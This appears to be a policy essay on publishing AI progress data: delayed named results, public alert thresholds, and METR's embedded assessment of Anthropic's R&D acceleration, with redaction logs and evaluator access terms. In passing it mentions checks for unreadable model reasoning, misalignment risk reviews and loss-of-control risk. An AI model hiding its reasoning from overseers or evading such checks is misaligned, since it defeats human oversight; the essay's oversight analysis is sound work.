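Publishing named results after a delay protects companies while their data are most sensitive. A six-month delay is too long to show the current frontier, because at METR's latest pace the time horizon more than triples in that time. But the named results would let forecasters match each model to its scores on other tests, identify which company caused an acceleration, and backtest their methods. The publisher should set the publication date when it tests the model, so that neither the company nor an embarrassed official can keep extending the delay. If the company releases the model sooner, the publisher has little reason to wait.

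Before the names come out, the publisher can privately compare each developer with its own past trend and state publicly whether any has departed from it. With five developers, if each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 23% of issues would contain a false alarm even if no developer had changed pace. To keep the rate at 5% per issue, each test needs a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

The table compares this alert with tests on pooled figures, again for a developer that doubles its pace from 14 to 28 points a year. It assumes that readings are quarterly, each developer's score has independent noise of 2 points, earlier trends are well measured, and the false-alarm rate is 5% per issue.

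| What the publisher tests | Chance of detecting the change after six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of all five developers | 30% | 80% |
| Each developer separately | 56% | over 99% |
| The frontier, if the faster developer is clearly in the lead | 80% | over 99% |

Testing the frontier works best when the leader speeds up, but it can miss a fast follower for most of a year. Testing each developer separately detects both cases, and after six months it is nearly twice as likely to detect them as testing the mean. A publisher with access to all the data should test both the frontier and each developer, using slightly stricter thresholds to allow for the extra test.

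The threshold for an alert has to be public. Normal statistical practice is the reverse, and *Magnitude tabular data* says agencies must keep the values of *p* and *k* secret. Readers can learn something from the absence of an alert only if they know what would have triggered one and trust that officials would have issued it. The alert can be brief and should give the direction and approximate size of the change and whether the developer is near the frontier, but leave out the method, the model and the company.

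No single remedy is enough, but some work well together. An official publisher could report the top score in 10-point bands, say how many developers are close to it, issue alerts under a fixed rule, and release named results after six months. The leader's exact score would stay private until then, but if the pace of progress doubled, readers would still have a good chance of finding out within two or three quarterly issues.

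Consent could shorten the delay further. British law lets statisticians publish a business's figures if the business agrees in writing, and some developers may be willing to be named. Before running the tests, the publisher should ask each developer for consent to publish a fixed list of figures, because a company that can decide afterwards will tend to agree only when the results are flattering.

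## Using outside evaluators who see confidential evidence

An outside team can work inside one company, where it studies internal data, interviews staff and sometimes tests unreleased models. It then publishes its conclusions, but the company can first remove details it considers confidential. Unlike pooling, this arrangement identifies the developer, so readers learn things about a specific company that they couldn't have found out for themselves. However, they have to trust the team for part of the reasoning.

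The fullest example so far is METR's assessment of AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic, which came out on 5 November 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took roughly half a person-year. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

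METR called the access unprecedented (quoted in Mowshowitz). It included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

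Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most of its employees, so METR could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz reports that the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold. They also made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which one could still argue for from the public models alone.

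Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, has grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Gregory Lewis raised this problem with capability scales, and here the choice of assumptions determines whether the estimated pace barely changes or nearly triples.

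When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later pace look faster.

METR weighed the public evidence together with confidential evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

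METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence on this.

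### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it didn't want confidential information to help its rivals move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

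METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found it hard even to describe some redactions without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

The table below sorts the evidence by conclusion. It also draws on Mowshowitz's account and Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

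| METR's conclusion | Evidence that readers can see | Evidence that Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | AECI scores and several analyses of them | Other measures, including estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up | Staff comments and polls | METR's main reasons |
| Nothing obvious will stop further acceleration over the next year | Staff reports of early "signs of life" in autonomous research | Analysis of bottlenecks, and forecasts for a future model |

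Readers can therefore check the conclusion about the past fairly well, but not the conclusions about the cause and the coming year, which matter more for a forecast.

### What a forecaster can infer

The published ranges give a rough idea of how much the hidden evidence contributed to the twofold estimate. The AECI analyses alone gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's overall judgement, based on all the evidence, was 1.3 to 3. The overall range is 14% narrower on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios. An estimate's precision is proportional to one divided by the square of its range, so the overall estimate is about 1.34 times as precise. Because the precisions of independent pieces of evidence add up, everything METR saw beyond the AECI contributed only about a third as much precision as the AECI did.

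This calculation treats the two ranges as the same kind of probability interval, though METR presented neither that way. Still, it suggests that the hidden evidence did little to narrow down the size of the acceleration. That evidence may have done more to explain the cause, although METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster also shouldn't treat the AECI's 1.9 as independent confirmation of METR's "about twice", because METR's estimate already includes it.

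Readers have little evidence of AI's part in the acceleration beyond METR's word. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is the main cause. If METR would reach that conclusion 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, its verdict should raise the forecaster's probability to 73%. If those rates were 60% and 40%, the probability would rise only to 50%. Nobody knows which pair is closer to METR's real rates, because there have been too few assessments like this to measure its accuracy. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the finding is unlikely to be wishful thinking.

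Without the intermediate figures, people can calculate very different results from the same assessment. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace depends on researcher output to the power 0.55, this means researchers produce about 2.9 times as much as they would without AI. That is close to Thomas Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from Anthropic's code, but Cotra gets about 10 from the same assessment.

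Cotra notes that capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If algorithms accounted for half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra considers a two- to threefold increase in that rate, which requires four to nine times the labour, and rounds up to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research is faster. Cotra calls the result very uncertain but says it is close to the 12 from the staff polls.

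The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic withheld would show whether algorithms are improving twice or three times as fast. Without them, forecasters can reasonably choose multipliers that differ more than threefold, and the choice greatly affects their forecasts. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year.

METR's conclusions already take the redacted evidence into account, so readers who adjust again for the redactions count that evidence twice. This is true even if METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish, as Mowshowitz takes it to imply.

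METR could also compare Anthropic's public wording with its private figures. Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was accurate, but a forecaster could easily have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.5 times.

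The wording matters because a doubling is Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic has since written in its S-1, the document a company files before going public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. However, the threshold compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow. If it was, the pace could have doubled by METR's measure without meeting the threshold.

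### How the terms have varied

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. The companies had no editorial control over the public report, as METR explains in a passage reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

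*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes this process from the evaluators' side. METR had to plan its argument about risk in advance and send the companies a questionnaire whose questions all clearly related to that argument. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, which all four companies said theirs did not, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. Secrecy can also make an evaluation worse, as well as harder to check. For months, only a very small group at METR could discuss all the material, and many new considerations came up when the group could finally talk to other researchers.

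An advantage of the questionnaire was that four companies were asked the same questions. At Anthropic, METR could follow up on whatever it found, but it learned about only one company. A recurring report needs both a common set of questions for several companies and room for evaluators to follow up on what they find.

In October, METR published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. METR wants evaluators to publish quickly and to disclose the scope of their work and any redactions. The assessment of Anthropic came out quickly, a week after METR's staff finished there.

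METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) opens with a brief disclosure of the reviewers' access and Anthropic's control over the text. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

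Anthropic has since agreed to less restrictive terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis but can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

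*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it could not assess. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

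### Verdicts or evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict, because there are no settled methods yet for judging the risk of losing control of AI. Evaluators therefore have no accepted standard to check a company against. With the evidence published, outside scientists could form their own view of what it means, though they would still have to trust that the evaluators aren't lying.

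Public evidence would also let companies learn from one another, since competitors find it legally and socially hard to exchange detailed information in private. It would bring in scientists who don't gain from faster development. It would also show which evaluators are competent, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that limited staff and the need to protect trade secrets make complete openness impossible.

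It is most clearly useful for companies to learn from one another about safety. If one company publishes a good way to monitor its agents, we want its rivals to copy it. Publishing evidence about faster research can do harm, because rivals who copy the methods will speed up too. Anthropic therefore has a serious reason for its redactions, but sensitive figures may not stay sensitive for long. METR had seen Anthropic's pretraining metrics by the end of October, and about a month after the assessment came out, Anthropic published its own loss curve, including unreleased models.

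Information can also leak through the evaluators. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information but considers both incidents near-misses. A group that works inside several rival companies is an especially attractive target, because a single break-in could expose data from all of them. Keeping each company's data on that company's own hardware, as Anthropic's arrangement may allow, would reduce the damage.

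Evaluators also depend on companies for access. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Money seems to be less of a problem, since METR took no payment from Anthropic and, according to METR's *Updates*, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Possible jobs at AI companies are another source of influence. One member of the team had been in talks with Anthropic about a role, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such conflicts will probably recur because so few people are qualified to do these assessments.

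An official publisher could depend less on companies' cooperation, because a government can compel disclosure. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the unredacted assessment. But companies might measure less if they can be forced to disclose the results. A company that never calculates its own pace of progress has no private figure like the 1.97 for an evaluator to compare with its public wording. Cautious staff may also stop writing down awkward estimates once they know outsiders will read them. To discourage this, the publisher can ask every company for the same measures in every issue and print a blank wherever a company has no figure. Evaluators can also work from raw records that companies need anyway, such as the dates when models entered internal use.

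### Publication terms for an official report

Before any work starts, the publisher and the company should agree on a short list of questions and make it public. The list should stay mostly the same between issues, because a single assessment gives forecasters only one data point. The questions could cover growth on an internal index, AI's part in research, and the dates when new models entered internal use. If the company later withdraws a question, as Anthropic did with the compute check, the report should print the question and the date it was withdrawn. The evaluators should keep perhaps a third of their time for issues nobody anticipated.

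The report also needs a redaction log. Lucas Sato of METR gave a simple example after METR evaluated GPT-5. The redactions were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of them affected METR's conclusions. A log for forecasters should also show which way the hidden evidence points, as in this invented example.

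| Withheld item | Conclusion it bears on | Effect on that conclusion | Reason for withholding | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Progress has doubled | Supports it | Could help rivals | 1 May 2027 |
| Account of a failed training run | Progress has doubled | Weakens it | Trade secret | 1 November 2027 |
| Forecast for an unreleased model | Acceleration will continue | Supports it | Unreleased product | When the model comes out, or by 1 November 2027 |

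The log should include evidence that never appeared in any draft. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence but contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. For that report, a log covering only redactions would have been empty.

Evaluators' statements about whether each conclusion depends on confidential evidence are more useful with numbers. The evaluators can give two probabilities, one based on public evidence alone and one based on everything they saw. Suppose they give 20% and 60% for the claim that AI caused most of a speed-up. The confidential evidence has then raised their odds sixfold, from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 2. A forecaster who trusts the evaluators can multiply their own odds by six, which would move a 10% estimate to 40% or a 40% estimate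 to 80%, without seeing the confidential evidence or adopting the evaluators' starting probability.

The company should have a fixed period, such as ten working days, to request redactions. If the two sides still disagree about a passage, the publisher can leave it blank, log it as disputed, and release the rest on schedule. Readers should be able to see what changed during this review. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

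Releasing the confidential evidence later lets readers judge the evaluators. Each item in the log needs a release date, and the company should have to give a new, specific reason for any extension. Forecasts are the easiest to release, because a forecast for an unreleased model loses most of its commercial value once the model is public. The publisher can also prove that nobody altered the forecast in the meantime. It adds a long random string to the text, runs the result through a standard hash function to get a short code, and prints the code in the report. When the text and the string are released, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches.

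Some evidence, such as the details of a training method, may stay too sensitive to publish for years. For that material, a second team should examine the same records and reach its own conclusion before reading the first team's. In the earlier example, one reliable verdict raised a forecaster's probability from 40% to 73%. A second verdict of equal quality would raise it to 91% if the teams' errors were independent. Any flaw in the company's data would mislead both teams, so their errors won't be fully independent, and the true figure would be between 73% and 91%.
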